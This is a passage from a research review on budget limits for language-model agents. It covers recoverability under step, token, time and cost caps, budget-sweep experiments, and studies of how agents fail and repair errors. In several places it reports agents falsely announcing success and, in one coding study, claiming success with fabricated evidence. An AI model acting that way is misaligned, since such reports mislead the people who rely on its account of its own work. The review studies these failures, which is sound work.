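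Some simple tasks need very large budgets. Suppose a task requires ten successes in a row, each with a probability of one half, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. The agent needs 2,046 attempts on average.

The calculation is much easier if success only has to be possible, or if it has to be certain. If any probability above 0 is enough, the quantile is the length of the shortest completion. This suggests extending slack to tasks that involve chance by subtracting the quantile from the remaining budget. Whether a repair still fits then depends on the required probability of success. With 7 steps left and the file still broken, slack is 3 if a lucky completion is enough, 0 if the agent should succeed 90% of the time, and −3 if it should succeed 99% of the time.

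Ummels and Baier also distinguish between what some policy can achieve and what every policy is guaranteed to achieve. Recoverability within budget concerns the best policy. A guarantee for every policy would have to cover one that reloads the same page forever, so no budget is large enough to guarantee recovery on most web tasks.

### How hard the calculation is

The obvious way to calculate *V* is to store one number for every combination of state and remaining budget. With 1,000 states and a cap of 100 steps, the table has about 100,000 entries, which a computer can handle easily. But a budget of a million tokens takes only seven digits to write, and each further digit makes the table ten times larger, so the table grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

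Haase and Kiefer investigate whether a cleverer method could avoid this. Their decision problem is whether some policy has at least a given probability of reaching the target with a total cost that meets a given condition.

If the agent can never return to an earlier state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the only condition is a single upper limit on cost. A computer can solve it with a modest amount of memory, but most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time. If the agent can return to earlier states, as when it retries a repair, the problem is EXP-complete, so the worst cases provably take exponential time.

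That last result covers conditions that combine several inequalities, such as a total either below 10 or between 20 and 30. Haase and Kiefer leave open whether a single upper limit is equally hard when the agent can return to earlier states. Deciding whether the total stays under a limit with a given probability is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, even when the agent has no choices to make and can't return to an earlier state.

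These results have limited relevance to step caps because they concern large numbers written compactly, and caps on agents are often between 20 and a few hundred steps. The number of states is a bigger obstacle, since a table would need a row for every possible condition of a website's database or a software project's files.

### Budgets that refill

In all these models the budget only goes down. *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that can refill, such as electric vehicles. In a consumption MDP, the resource has a fixed capacity, each action uses some or none of it, and certain states, called reload states, refill it to capacity.

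*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent can hold at most 20 units of a resource. Trying to reach the goal from the base uses 5 units and has an even chance of success. Returning to the base after a failed attempt uses 3. Going from the base to the charger uses 2, and coming back uses 1.

Without the charger, an agent that starts at the base with 20 units can make two attempts, which leaves 4 units, too few for a third. Its chance of success is therefore 0.75. With the charger, the agent should make an attempt whenever it has at least 10 units at the base, because 10 units cover the attempt, the return and the trip to the charger. With fewer, it should recharge. Each full charge is enough for two attempts, and the agent eventually succeeds with probability 1.

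An agent can therefore regain recoverability after losing it. At the base with 4 units, the agent cannot reach the goal on what it has left, because a single attempt takes 5, so its slack is −1. After a visit to the charger, it is back at the base with 19 units and a slack of 14, whereas under a fixed cap slack can never rise.

Whether the task was lost at 4 units is partly a matter of definition. If the recursion includes the charger, *V* was 1 all along, because the detour was one of the options. At the base with 1 unit, the agent can't reach the charger, so the task is lost under either definition. When refills are possible, an agent therefore needs to track how much budget it needs to reach the next refill, as well as how much it needs to finish.

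Frequent refills don't make up for too little capacity. Suppose the agent starts at the charger with a capacity of 10. It arrives at the base with 9 units, and if its attempt fails, it has 1 unit left and is stranded, so its chance of success is 0.5. With a capacity of 11, it arrives with 10 units, can always get back to the charger after a failure, and succeeds with probability 1.

For these systems, both papers give polynomial-time algorithms, so the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the problem description. The algorithms calculate the lowest safe level for each state instead of storing a value for every possible level. This works partly because they search only for policies that never run out and that succeed with probability 1, rather than, say, 0.9.

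The polynomial-time algorithm also relies on every refill restoring full capacity. No such algorithm is known for energy models, in which refills can add arbitrary amounts. Refills for language-model agents, such as a compacted context window or money earned during a task, usually restore a variable amount, so they look more like those in energy models.

### What a language-model agent does not supply

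*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes software for this kind of calculation. Storm can check, for example, whether the probability of reaching a target within 20 steps is at least 0.9. But the user has to supply a formal model of the system, with its states, actions, probabilities and costs.

Nobody has such a model for a language-model agent working on a website or a software project. The state includes every file or database entry that could affect the result, and an action can be any text the model might write. Costs are also uncertain. The models above can handle random costs with known probabilities, but a developer rarely knows in advance how likely a test suite is to take three minutes instead of five seconds.

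Most of these results also assume that the policy can depend on the full state. Hensel and colleagues warn that such an analysis can produce unrealistic policies, and give the example of a guessing game in which the player already knows the secret. In the web shop, a policy with access to the full state would correct the wrong delivery address immediately, even if nothing on the screen showed that it was wrong.

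An agent that sees only the screen may therefore be unable to achieve a high *V*. A *V* of 0 is more informative, because if no policy with full access can succeed within the budget, no agent can.

Haase and Kiefer also assume that every policy eventually reaches the target, so only the cost is uncertain. Agents that loop or stop early don't satisfy this assumption.

Researchers can measure prefix values without a model through repeated restarts, as Shen and colleagues do. Extending these estimates to other budgets requires further assumptions, and small errors can matter a lot. If five of ten trial repairs work, the true success rate could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. To have a 90% chance of fixing the file and finishing the task, the agent needs 5 steps if the rate is 0.7 and 10 if it is 0.3.

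The assumption that attempts are independent may be even less safe. In the example, a failed repair doesn't change the chance that the next attempt will work. Suppose instead that in half of all runs the agent understands the problem and fixes the file at once, while in the other half it misunderstands the problem and repeats the same useless edit. The first attempt still works half the time, and the chance of success with 4 steps left is still 0.5, but it remains 0.5 with 7 steps left or even 7,000.

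## Experiments that change the budget

Nobody can calculate the shortest way to complete a task on a real website or software project, so it is hard to prove that a failed run had too little budget left. But a tester can raise the budget and see whether the failure disappears. A budget sweep runs the same agent on the same tasks with several different budgets.

Suppose a tester runs the shop agent ten times with a cap of 40 steps. Five runs succeed, after 14, 18, 22, 26 and 33 steps. Two end with a false announcement of success, after 16 and 25 steps. Three are still going at step 40. Lower caps would have given these results:

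| Cap | Succeeded | Cut off by the cap | Ended by a false announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A cap of 20 steps cuts off seven runs. Only three of them succeed by step 40 when allowed to continue, so the budget caused those three failures. In a fourth run, the agent uses the extra steps only to make a false announcement. The other three could be in a dead end, looping, or close to finishing.

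If a failure disappears under a larger cap, the smaller cap was limiting this agent, but a more careful agent might have finished in 20 steps. The agent also may not have used the extra steps to repair a mistake, since the run that took 33 steps may just have been slow.

It also matters whether the extra budget lengthens one attempt or allows more attempts. A longer attempt gives the agent time to repair its mistakes. Fresh attempts start without those mistakes, so they can raise the success rate even if every mistake is beyond repair. Only longer attempts therefore give direct evidence of recoverability.

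### Reading small caps off long runs

The tester in this example needed ten runs for the whole table instead of thirty. If the agent doesn't know its cap, its first 20 steps can't depend on whether the cap is 20 or 40. Cutting the long runs off at step 20 therefore gives the same success rate, on average, as rerunning the agent with a cap of 20.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) use truncation to compare their long runs with published tests that limit time or turns. They check how many tokens their agents had used by the time the published limit would have stopped them.

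The argument fails if the agent knows its limit. The one-legged robot, for example, learned to throw itself forward at the end of 300 steps. Cutting its run off at step 200 removes the dive, but a robot trained with a limit of 200 would have dived at step 200. A language-model agent that knows it has 40 steps may use ten of them for checks that it would skip if it had only 20. In both cases, truncation makes the smaller limit look worse than it is. If a tight limit makes the agent rush and make mistakes, truncation makes that limit look better than it is.

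The argument can also fail because of the harness, for instance if it warns the agent five steps before the end. If the scorer grades whatever work exists at the cap, the tester needs a copy of the agent's work from step 20, because unfinished work sometimes passes.

### Steps

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a coding agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which require changes to real software projects. They capped its tool calls at 50, 60 or 70. Each call runs a command in a terminal, so the cap works much like a step limit. They also tested the agent with a Budget Tracker, which adds the number of calls used and remaining to the prompt.

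| Cap | Solved | Average calls used | Solved with Budget Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 55.4% |
| 60 | 53.2% | 50.7 | – |
| 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 70.0% |

Allowing 20 more calls in a single attempt let the agent solve 131 more tasks. Raising the lowest cap from 50 to 60 calls added an average of 4.7 calls per task. Each run could add at most 10, so at least about 47% of runs must have reached the cap of 50, assuming the agent otherwise behaved the same.

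With the Budget Tracker, the agent solved 93 more tasks under the same cap of 50 calls, and it used about as many calls as before. At least 93 of the tasks it originally failed could therefore be finished within 50 calls. On those tasks, the agent without the tracker started with enough budget but used too much of it along the way.

Agents can still benefit from much longer runs. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes hacking tests in which AISI's partner Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Larger budgets substantially improved results for both older and newer models, but models from around November 2025 gained more and kept improving at the higher limits.

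### Agents that stop before the cap

Web search gives a different picture. Liu and colleagues tested an agent that could search and open pages, with a separate cap on each tool. Its design, known as ReAct, simply alternates reasoning and actions. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as follows:

| Cap per tool | Correct | Average searches | Questions that reached the search cap |
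|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 9.2% |
| 50 | 12.4% | 14.0 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 0% |

The plateau occurs because raising the cap can't change anything if no run reaches it. The agent stopped when it treated its answer as good enough or got stuck, and nearly nine times in ten it had no correct answer. On a set of customer-service tasks, the agent averaged 6.6 calls per task, and caps of 30 and 50 calls gave identical results.

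These failures persisted under a larger budget, but the Budget Tracker, which shows the search agent its remaining calls, reduced them. The agent improved from 12.6% to 14.6% with a cap of 100 calls, and from 10.3% to 12.8% with a cap of 10. These gains of 2 to 2.5 points are small, given that repeated runs vary by about one point, but scores rose for all three models on all three sets of search questions. The tracker also starts with brief advice on how to use tools at different budget levels, so the call count may not explain the whole gain.

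Liu and colleagues then built a larger system, BATS, which checks each proposed answer and decides whether to continue, change direction or start again with the calls that remain. It scored 24.6%, and 18.7% when they made it stop at the first answer that passed its own check. So about half of its advantage over the simple agent came from attempts it made after it already had an answer, and that part of the advantage is weak evidence about repair.

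### Tokens

UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its own hacking tasks. Agents failed to solve about 8% of the tasks within 10 million tokens but solved them within 50 million. This is fairly direct evidence about recoverability, because the extra tokens lengthened single attempts. A run that succeeds after 30 million tokens was still recoverable at 10 million, even if it was going badly.

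Each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes more extra tokens than the last. UK AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the smallest number of tokens used in a successful run on each task rises with the time a skilled human would need. The fitted exponent is between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore rules out the longest tasks first. UK AISI interprets this scaling as evidence that each task requires some minimum number of tokens. That seems plausible, but the smallest number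 observed is only an upper bound on that minimum, and a better agent may succeed with fewer tokens.

Caps also affect forecasts. UK AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of hacking task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. UK AISI acknowledges that the lower cap artificially reduces success rates, but has kept it partly because the models otherwise succeed too often for a time horizon to be calculated. A failure under such a cap is weak evidence about what an agent could recover from in ordinary use.

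McFadyen and colleagues extended the sweeps to software, mathematics and medicine, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens. They also let agents submit up to 999 answers, and in one condition the agents learned whether each answer was correct. A wrong final answer, which is fatal under the fixed-cap definition because it ends the run, therefore became a mistake the agent could repair. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark, so comparing these results with ordinary scores mixes the effects of a larger budget and a looser submission rule.

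More tokens didn't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Without such a check, an agent may not notice a mistake even when it has plenty of budget to repair it.

A smaller study, *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026), starts from a single ReAct run and separately tests several ways of using extra tokens. HotPotQA contains questions that require facts from Wikipedia, FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy, with token use relative to a single run in brackets.

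| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 38.3% | 62.2% | 75.7% |
| Revise the answer, no new actions | 39.2% (1.35×) | 63.7% (1.71×) | 85.9% (1.28×) |
| Three runs, majority vote | 44.4% (3.04×) | 63.3% (3.07×) | 79.2% (3.07×) |
| Three runs, combined by the model | 42.8% (3.86×) | 66.7% (4.29×) | 87.7% (3.75×) |
| Up to seven runs with criticism in between | 46.0% (5.08×) | 78.4% (5.34×) | 84.7% (1.53×) |

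Most of these methods add more attempts, and only revision works on the existing run. Revision fixed many mathematics answers using 28% more tokens, presumably because the record of the run already contained everything needed to find the error. On the Wikipedia questions, the gain was smaller than the variation between repeated experiments. An agent that never found the right page can't correct its answer without searching again.

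As Simhadri points out, the last row is too optimistic because the retries stop as soon as an answer matches the answer key, which a deployed agent doesn't have.

Simhadri's budget curves are also not a sweep in the sense used here, because no run had a token limit. Simhadri sorted the finished questions by tokens used, from fewest to most, and calculated the accuracy on as many as a given total would cover. Suppose four questions used 1,000, 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, and the agent got only the last one wrong. The curve is at 100% for a total of 4,000 tokens and 75% for 10,000. It reflects which questions used few tokens and doesn't show what would happen to a longer run if someone cut it short.

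### Context space

Testers have to free up space in the context window during very long runs. McFadyen and colleagues use compaction, which replaces the earlier turns with a summary once the history exceeds 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models.

Compaction works like a visit to a reload state, except that it uses some of the token budget. The amount is often small, and compaction can save tokens overall. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens and the agent rereads its whole history every time. Over 130 steps, it reads about 17 million tokens. If it compacts its history to a 5,000-token summary halfway through, it reads about 9 million, including rereading the history once more to write the summary.

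The larger drawback is that the summary leaves out detail. If an agent tried a repair at step 12 and the summary doesn't mention it, the agent may try the same repair again at step 80. How much this matters depends on the task. Liu and colleagues found that their search agent did about as well when they deleted the results of earlier searches as when they kept them, and that deleting them cost less. An agent editing a large program may depend more on such details.

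These experiments don't isolate the effect of context space, because a larger token budget with compaction changes two resources at once. UK AISI used compaction for its 50-million-token runs and says it can't separate the surrounding software's contribution from the model's.

### Time

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. More than half of the failed runs timed out, and for some harnesses the share was about 68%.

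As in the shop example, some of those runs would have failed anyway, so Buchanan and colleagues also gave some agents more time per task. With the usual limits, the choice of harness made a 20-percentage-point difference for GPT-5.4, which disappeared with more time. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the difference shrank from 30 points to 5. The extra time lengthened single attempts, so most of the apparent difference in ability between harnesses was due to speed.

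They also found tasks whose limits were too tight for anyone. The task writers had based the limits on their own use of time, processors and memory, and in some cases even the reference solution reached the memory or disk limit. Such a task may be infeasible from the start, so a failed run on it may not contain a fatal step. Buchanan and colleagues raised the limits that caused trouble so that the reference solution and its tests had at least 1.5 times the resources they needed.

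This rule shows that a task is feasible for someone who already knows the answer. The reference solution only has to run, but an agent also has to spend time working out what to do. A limit of 1.5 times the reference time may therefore leave an agent too little time to correct a mistake, or even to finish a perfect first attempt.

### Money and time together

An accounting error at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave an unusually clean example of what a larger budget can achieve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) asked five models to prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each agent had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

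GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. The money limit was tighter than the time limit. Astra's successful runs cost about $15 an hour. At that rate, $300 lasts 20 hours, and reaching the time limit would cost over $1,000.

Astra's prices weren't public at the time, so the harness charged its tokens at the rates of an older model, which were about half as high. When the meter reached $300, the agent had really spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected this by truncation, recalculating the costs and counting only the solutions that had cost at most $300. This excluded a disproof of problem 1, which the agent had completed after spending $405.

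A sweep is meant to find runs like that one. The agent had no solution at $300, but it had one after spending another $105 in the same attempt. It failed under the official limit because of the budget, and its later success didn't depend on a lucky second attempt.

The truncation is imperfect because the agent could check its remaining budget. When it had spent $300 at real prices, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. Adamczewski and Bloom note that an agent with the correct figure might have paced itself differently. It might have found the disproof sooner, or given up on it.

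They also made further attempts with larger budgets and varying agent set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The increase from two to five combines the effects of longer attempts and more attempts. Every success on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so length mattered. But two of the three attempts at each of problems 548 and 571 failed, so luck or the set-up mattered as well. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

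Astra's costs for problem 74 vary almost sixfold between attempts. With a limit of $200, both official successes would have been too expensive and Astra would have scored zero, even though four of its six attempts at problem 74 cost less than that.

Astra attempted 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures between two and five times without success. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the results, someone had solved 17 of the original 68, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. At least 12 of the conjectures that Astra never solved in the paper could therefore be proved or disproved.

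### When a longer attempt stops helping

The gains from adding budget to one long attempt eventually slow down. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long sessions with independent attempts for four agent systems, using budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measures solution quality with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds.

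Independent attempts give a baseline for measuring the gain from a larger budget. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, all of equal quality on average, the first side has a 10/11 chance of producing the best one. Those are ten-to-one odds, so ten times as many tokens add exactly 400 Elo points. A long session can gain more than this at first because the agent builds on its earlier work. Later it gains less, and additional tokens then improve the result more if they are used for fresh attempts. When this change happens varies between agents and tasks.

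The point at which starting over becomes better than continuing probably comes later when a fresh attempt has a lot to rebuild. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among several attempts worked best for questions without a persistent environment and worst for tasks in which the agent changes files or runs programs.

Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, to help find a sensible limit. In the ten shop runs, it is 94 steps with a cap of 20, about 60 with a cap of 30 and about 55 with a cap of 40. If the three remaining runs are stuck, a cap of 60 raises it to about 67. UK AISI and Irregular saw the same fall and rise on their difficult tasks. They expect the rise because extra budget eventually only prolongs runs in which the agent has made a fatal error, taken a fruitless path or met a problem it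 can't solve. The measure doesn't distinguish between these causes, or between a hopeless run at step 60 and one that would succeed at step 200.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents that had to improve another model's scores by training it. When the target was GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder targets, progress plateaued. The agents used their remaining tokens to make smaller adjustments to their initial strategy, even when the task required a different one.

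## What the records of failed runs show

Rerunning every failure with a larger budget is expensive, so most researchers work from records of the original runs. A record contains each action and its result, but researchers usually can't tell from it how far the agent was from finishing.

### Household tasks with a known distance to the goal

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* by using ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it in the right place. ALFWorld has a hand-coded planner that can work out a complete plan from the current state. The length of that plan measures the distance to the goal, and a step counts as an error if it makes the plan longer.

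They ran two small models on 134 games with a cap of 50 steps, repeating each game three or four times on average.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 416 |
| Successful runs | 51.4% | 31.7% |
| Runs with at least one error | 201 | 258 |
| Position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Plan later returned to its earlier length | 60.2% | 63.2% |
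| Run succeeded despite the error | 10.0% | 7.8% |

The last three rows cover only the runs with an error. The Llama figures leave out three of the 16 batches, which Lin and colleagues abandoned because the planner took more than two minutes on at least one state.

In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent returned to its position before the first error, or to an equally good one. Yet fewer than about one in ten succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that "what kills the trajectory is the budget spent undoing the damage".

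### Testing the budget explanation

A run that makes an error can succeed only if it later brings the plan back to its earlier length, because the plan has to shrink to nothing. All the successes after an error therefore come from runs that recovered. About 20 of 121 recovered runs succeeded for Qwen, and about 20 of 163 for Llama. Agents that had undone their first error still did far worse than agents that had never made one, which by the same arithmetic succeeded 78% of the time for Qwen and 71% for Llama.

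Agents seem to have had many steps left after the first error, so the number of steps a repair takes may not explain the difference. If nearly all the failed runs lasted 50 steps, the first error came around step 18 for Qwen and step 10 for Llama, leaving over 30 steps and about 40. On the same assumption, successful runs averaged 18 steps for Qwen and 13 for Llama. The runs with errors were probably on harder games, but many agents must have had enough steps left for a short repair and the rest of the task.

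Suppose an agent with a 50-step budget has taken 17 steps and needs 10 more. Its slack, the number of steps it can lose and still finish, is 23. Step 18 is an error that adds 3 steps to the plan, and the agent undoes it in the next three steps. It now has 29 steps left and needs 10, so the error and its repair have used only 4 steps of slack. If the agent still fails, it lost most of its slack later. Another agent might take 25 steps to undo the same error, which would leave it 7 steps for a 10-step plan, and it would fail because the repair took too long. Lin and colleagues report how often the plan returned to its earlier length but not how long that took, so both agents would look the same in their figures.

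There is some evidence for the later losses. Lin and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same game, which keeps the difficulty constant, and measured how strongly a correct step is associated with correct earlier steps. The coefficient was 0.40 for Qwen and 0.27 for Llama (zero would mean no association) when only steps that made progress counted as correct, but close to zero when every step that didn't lengthen the plan counted. This suggests that agents that stop making progress tend to stay stuck, even if they do no further damage.

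The timing of the first error is harder to interpret. When the first error came early, only 2.9% of the Qwen runs and 5.6% of the Llama runs succeeded. Runs with late first errors succeeded more often, but there were only 18 of them for Qwen and 11 for Llama. The comparison may also be biased if Lin and colleagues measured lateness as a fraction of the run's length, because success ends a run and so makes its errors look later. An error at step 10 comes halfway through a run that succeeds at step 20, but only a fifth of the way through one that continues to the cap.

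Their figures also imply, though they don't discuss it, that about 68 of Qwen's 249 failures and 46 of Llama's 284 contained no error. No step in these runs made the plan longer, so the task remained achievable in principle, but the agent didn't shorten the plan often enough before step 50. These are probably the study's clearest cases of agents that failed only because the budget ran out, although an agent that was looping would have used up a larger budget without finishing too.

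The direct test would be to give these agents a longer step cap, which nobody did. But the existing records could answer part of the question. The planner gives a plan length at every step, so one could check whether the plan still fit within the remaining steps once the agent had undone its error. If it did, the run was still recoverable at that point; otherwise it was probably lost, though a hand-coded planner may miss a shorter route.

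### Confidence near the cap

At each step, the agents also stated their confidence in their action and their likelihood of completing the task. At the step where they made their first error, their stated confidence in the action averaged 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama.

The models' forecasts for the whole task got worse toward the end. In steps 41 to 50, Qwen's forecasts were on average 42 percentage points above the share of those runs that succeeded, and Llama's were 83 points above. Llama's average forecast was therefore at least 83%, while at most 17% of those runs succeeded. Both models were underconfident about their individual actions, though. An agent can correctly judge that its next step is sensible and still overestimate its chance of finishing in time.

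The number of steps taken so far predicted whether a run would fail better than Qwen's or Llama's forecasts did. Given one moment from a successful run and one from a failed run, the step count correctly identified which was which about 76% of the time, because successful runs tended to finish early. Qwen's forecasts did so 53% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and Llama's only 29%, worse than guessing.

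This result depends on the task. Lin and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 HotpotQA questions, with a cap of six steps. Its runs were so short that the step count was useless for distinguishing successes from failures, and its own forecasts worked better. But it was overconfident at every step, by 61 points in the late steps, although that figure comes from only 13 forecasts.

### When coding errors become permanent

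No planner exists for most real tasks, so somebody has to read the records and judge. Zhao and colleagues did this for command-line coding agents. They combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three harnesses, and kept the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with the most complete records. This left 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 had failed.

Each failed run has three labeled moments: the decisive error, the "lock-in" after which no successful correction was seen, and the first visible sign of trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people checked each run and settled the final ones. The two agreed closely on the timing, perhaps partly because they were checking the same draft.

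The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at around step 12 and the first visible sign at around step 16. The typical gap between error and lock-in was only one step, and 39% of the runs had no gap. The median steps for error and lock-in are further apart than that because 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

One example from Zhao and colleagues raises doubts about what lock-in means. An agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent began building in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6. The agent got an error message revealing the problem at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. Moving the finished pages into the repository would probably have taken only a few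 commands, so the task looks recoverable in principle at step 23, and perhaps within budget too.

The example shows why it matters that by "unrecoverable" Zhao and colleagues mean only that nobody observed a recovery.

What the agents did after lock-in also suggests that many of them had steps to spare:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Median further steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that couldn't change the result | 28% | 9 |
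| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Gave up | 18% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 |

In successful runs, a recovery took a median of 5 steps. An agent that uses 21 steps on the wrong problem usually has room for a 5-step repair of the right one, so misdiagnosis is a bigger obstacle than the budget. Successful agents also made mistakes, and 71% of their runs included at least one recovery. They differed from failed agents more in how they reacted, with 92% of successful runs responding to at least one error signal before lock-in, compared with 37% of failed runs.

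Zhao and colleagues found that failed recoveries took longer than successful ones, with a median of 12 steps, and suggested limiting the effort an agent puts into recovery. The comparison is a little unfair, because a recovery attempt ends when it succeeds but can otherwise continue until the agent gives up or the run ends. A limit of 5 steps would also have cut off up to half of the successful recoveries.

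They also tested whether another model could spot lock-in from the first part of a record. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time. But even when given the task's requirements, it caught only 29% of the runs that had already locked in, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures in advance. Some of those misses may not be mistakes, because a run could still have been recoverable after its supposed lock-in.

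The bigger limitation for questions about budgets is that Zhao and colleagues dropped the 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs that ended abnormally or never completed. They acknowledge that leaving out runs that timed out may bias the results. On the same benchmark, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed runs timed out. The study is therefore a good source on how agents fail when they have time, but not on how often they run out of it.

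### How often runs end at the cap

Other studies keep and count the runs that hit a limit. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, with a cap of 30 steps. A run succeeded only if the agent did the task and left all unrelated files unchanged. The share of runs that reached the cap ranged from 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 58% for EuroLLM-9B, the weakest model. The study also retested six of the models with a cap of 50 steps.

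| | Reached the cap of 30 | Success, cap of 30 | Success, cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 38.6% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 34.6% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34% | 24.1% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 12.5% | 13.7% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 58% | 10.8% | 11.9% |

Extra steps helped the weaker models little, although the first column alone might suggest that they badly needed them. Twenty more steps raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate by only 1.9 percentage points, the largest gain, or about one success for every 18 runs that had reached the cap. For EuroLLM-9B, it was about one in 50. Ranaldi and colleagues attribute this to agents spending the extra steps on repeated inspections and unproductive edits. By contrast, 20 more tool calls raised the success rate of Liu and colleagues' coding agent by 26 points.

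The cap of 30 was generous for these tasks, since a reference solution takes two to five actions, not counting switches between applications. EuroLLM-9B still used up its allowance, partly on malformed actions that the harness couldn't carry out, an average of five per task.

Even a count of failures at the cap depends on how researchers label them. Ranaldi and colleagues gave each failed run one of five labels, and "reached the cap" accounts for 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. That is about 38% of all its runs, although 58% reached the cap. Some of the runs that make up the difference may have succeeded, since the scorer judges whatever files exist when the run ends. But EuroLLM-9B had too few successes to account for all of them, so at least 9% of its runs must have reached the cap, failed and received another label, such as "wrong output".

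The harness also affects how many runs reach the step cap. WorldBench treats an agent as stuck and ends the run after five identical actions in a row. Without that rule, the same agent might continue to the 30-step cap.

### How often agents correct their errors

A recovery rate can be just as hard to interpret, although it seems like a more direct measure. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) studied runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, before training it to recover from errors. The tasks came from BFCL-v3, which tests the use of software functions over several turns, and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked every clear error and whether the agent later corrected it.

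| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79% | 96% |
| Steps with an error | 16% | 29% |
| Erroneous steps later corrected | 19% | 17% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent corrected all of them | 18% | 3% |

These rates are much lower than the roughly 60% in ALFWorld, but the two figures measure different things. In ALFWorld, an agent can recover by accident, because only the length of the plan matters. Li and Cai's judge counted an error as corrected only if the agent acted to fix it and the record showed, beyond the agent's own claim, that the fix had worked.

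A correction rate of 17% also doesn't mean that the other 83% of errors ruined their runs. On τ²-Bench, only about 7% of the runs had no errors or had all of them corrected, but the same untrained model solved 34% of the tasks in Li and Cai's main evaluation. If the judged runs succeeded at about the same rate, roughly a quarter of all runs succeeded despite at least one uncorrected error. Either many of these errors were harmless, or the judge was too strict.

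Some repairs take very few steps. In one run, the agent had to set a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. It converted the amount to $2,857.14, but in the same step it set the limit to $20,000. It noticed the mistake and fixed it in the next step. An agent that notices an error like this can fix it with almost any remaining budget.

Li and Cai's training method improved recovery slightly. Compared with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, it raised the share of corrected errors by 2.5 percentage points and the share of fully corrected runs by 2.7. It also reduced the number of errors, so its higher task scores can't all be due to better recovery.

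### Cut-off runs and untried repairs

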